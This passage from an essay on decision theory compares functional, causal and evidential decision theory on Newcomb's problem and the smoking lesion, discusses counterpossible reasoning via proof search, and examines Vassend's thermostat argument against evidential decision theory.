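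In functional decision theory (FDT), the agent sets the output of her decision function, and both her act and the forecast depend on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as CDT with a broader kind of dependence, which they call subjunctive dependence. For example, two calculators give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. If the sum had a different answer, both would display it. A good predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision function in a similar way, because the predictor models that function. A lesion doesn't model anything, so FDT treats its link to smoking as only a correlation.

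Their version of the smoking lesion makes the comparison easy, because smoking is worth $1,000 and surviving is worth $1,000,000:

| What the agent does with the model | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the act (CDT) | Both boxes, by $1,000 | Smoke, by $1,000 |
| Sets the output of her decision function (FDT) | One box, by $979,000 | Smoke, by $1,000 |
| Conditions on the act (EDT) | One box, by $979,000 | Abstain, if smoking raises her estimated risk by more than 0.1 percentage points |

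FDT therefore matches EDT in one problem and CDT in the other, so it is hard to call FDT a version of either. Like a CDT agent, an FDT agent changes a node in a graph and follows the effects, but she changes a different node. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents all three theories in one framework. A shared notation like this makes their differences easier to see, but doesn't make them the same theory.

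A common objection is that the arrow from decision to forecast isn't real. In the forum discussion *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, one contributor replaces it with arrows from the agent's original state to both her decision and the money. Another imagines that after the predictor has recognised a one-boxer and filled the box, someone takes control of her and makes her take both boxes. Her act changes but the million presumably stays in the box, so the forecast didn't depend on the act itself.

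This is consistent with both Spohn's account and FDT, since neither implies that the physical act affects the forecast. The objection is more serious for Spohn if it concerns timing. The predictor examined the agent yesterday, and her state today can't have caused what the predictor did then. A firm intention formed before the forecast could have affected it, but she still has to decide whether to act on that intention when she faces the boxes. A two-boxer will say that she should have intended to take one box and should now take both. Spohn's model avoids this conclusion only if forming the intention settles what she will do.

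FDT avoids the problem of timing because a function has the same output yesterday and today. But if the agent's decision function returns "one box" for this input, it cannot logically return "two boxes", so to evaluate two-boxing she has to reason about what would follow from a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the theory's main drawback compared with CDT. They consider it a technical difficulty, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The analogy with unproved conjectures helps less when the agent already knows what her function returns.

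Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe the difficulty in more detail. Suppose two prisoners each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other prisoner copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, cooperating yields an average of 1.6 and defecting 1.4. To calculate this, the agent needs a graph in which the other prisoner's choice depends on her own algorithm. But she may not recognise that algorithm in another programming language. It is even less clear what a change in her algorithm's output implies for a program that is only similar to it.

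Soares and Fallenstein also consider replacing the graph with a search for proofs. The procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some act would lead to each one. When the agent faces an exact copy of itself, the procedure finds no proof that either act leads to 3, then proves that cooperating leads to 2, so the agent cooperates. But the procedure can fail when it evaluates a different program. Suppose a program always outputs "low", which yields 1, although "medium" would yield 2 and "high" would yield 3. Because the program provably doesn't output "medium", the statement "if it outputs medium, it gets 3" is true by logic alone. If the search tries "medium" before "high", it wrongly identifies "medium" as the best choice. Soares and Fallenstein explain that this doesn't happen when the procedure evaluates its own choice, provided arithmetic is consistent.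 Even then, the procedure works only when a proof exists, which is a problem if outcomes depend on chance.

FDT also needs a way to distinguish predictors from lesions. A 99% accurate predictor might simulate the agent's reasoning, or it might test her for a gene that makes people take one box. Her choice is equally good evidence about the forecast in both cases. But the gene test doesn't compute anything like her decision function, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes in that case, as CDT does. Whether FDT agrees with CDT or EDT can therefore depend on how the predictor works, which Newcomb's problem doesn't specify.

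### What still differs when the acts coincide

Agents can also do the same thing for different reasons. An EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because learning that she had done so would be good news. An FDT agent does it because the predictor's model of her would return the same answer, and a UDT agent because one-boxing is part of the best policy. A CDT agent might do it because she suspects she is the predictor's simulation. These reasons lead to different acts if the problem changes. If the boxes are transparent, the EDT agent takes both, but the FDT and UDT agents still take one. If the simulation doesn't care what the real agent gets, the CDT agent has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

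Agents who do the same thing can also disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. She would probably take the $1 only if she had a special reason, such as a stranger nearby who was paying a lot for $1 bills. Suppose the stranger would pay $50. Conditional on taking the $1, she expects to end up with about $50, so V is about $50. But if she thinks a stranger is very unlikely to be there, U is close to $1, because without a stranger she would just have the $1. She should take the $100 under both theories, but a CDT agent thinks taking the $1 would have left her about $99 worse off, while an EDT agent calculates a difference of only about $50.

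Vassend argues that EDT can recommend the right act and still fail to capture the reason for it. In his main example, someone has a computer that works most of the time, doesn't know how to repair it, and has no repair shop nearby. She should leave it alone, for two reasons. Leaving it alone won't change how likely it is to work, and anything she tries will make it less likely to work. Vassend claims that an EDT agent can't accept both reasons.

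A numerical example with a thermostat illustrates his argument. Suppose hot and cold days are equally common, and a room is comfortable only if the thermostat's setting suits the weather. The thermostat adjusts itself and chooses the right setting on 90% of days. If an agent fixes it at either setting, the room is comfortable only half the time. In CDT, fixing the setting removes the arrow from the weather to the thermostat, while doing nothing leaves the graph and its probabilities unchanged. The probability of comfort is therefore 90% before she considers any act, 90% if she does nothing, and 50% if she interferes.

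An EDT agent has only one set of probabilities, so her overall probability of comfort has to be an average over her own possible acts:

P(comfort) = Σ_a P(comfort | a) P(a)

If she thinks there is a 20% chance that she will interfere, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. Doing nothing then raises the probability from 82% to 90%, so she can't say that it makes no difference. More generally, a weighted average is below its highest term unless all the lower terms have zero weight.

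Vassend presents this as a contradiction for every rational EDT agent, but an agent who is certain that she will do nothing can accept both claims. The proof requires only that some assignment of probabilities to the acts be consistent with her other beliefs. Assigning zero probability to every kind of interference meets this requirement, and Vassend allows conditional probabilities for acts with zero probability. This doesn't much help an agent who is still deciding, so the argument mostly holds for her.

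The EDT agent still leaves the thermostat alone, because 90% is better than 50%. Vassend objects that she can't simply set her overall probability of comfort to the 90% she has observed in the past. But she arguably shouldn't, since a person who might break her thermostat tomorrow should be less confident of a comfortable room. She can use the 90% figure as the probability of comfort if nobody interferes, which is all she needs to compare her options.

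Vassend would reply that an evidentialist needs to know which probabilities she is entitled to use, and that causal reasoning supplies the answer. If people usually leave a thermostat alone because it is already working well, records of untouched thermostats will make doing nothing look better than it is. An evidentialist can correct for this by conditioning on how well the thermostat was working. But if she may choose her conditional probabilities however she likes, Vassend points out, she could set P(cancer | smoking) equal to P(cancer | do(smoking)). EDT would then give the same advice as CDT about the smoking lesion, without tickles or ratifiability, and the two theories would hardly differ. He doubts that any evidentialist would accept this. For the agreement to mean something, an evidentialist has to justify those probabilities without first asking what smoking causes.
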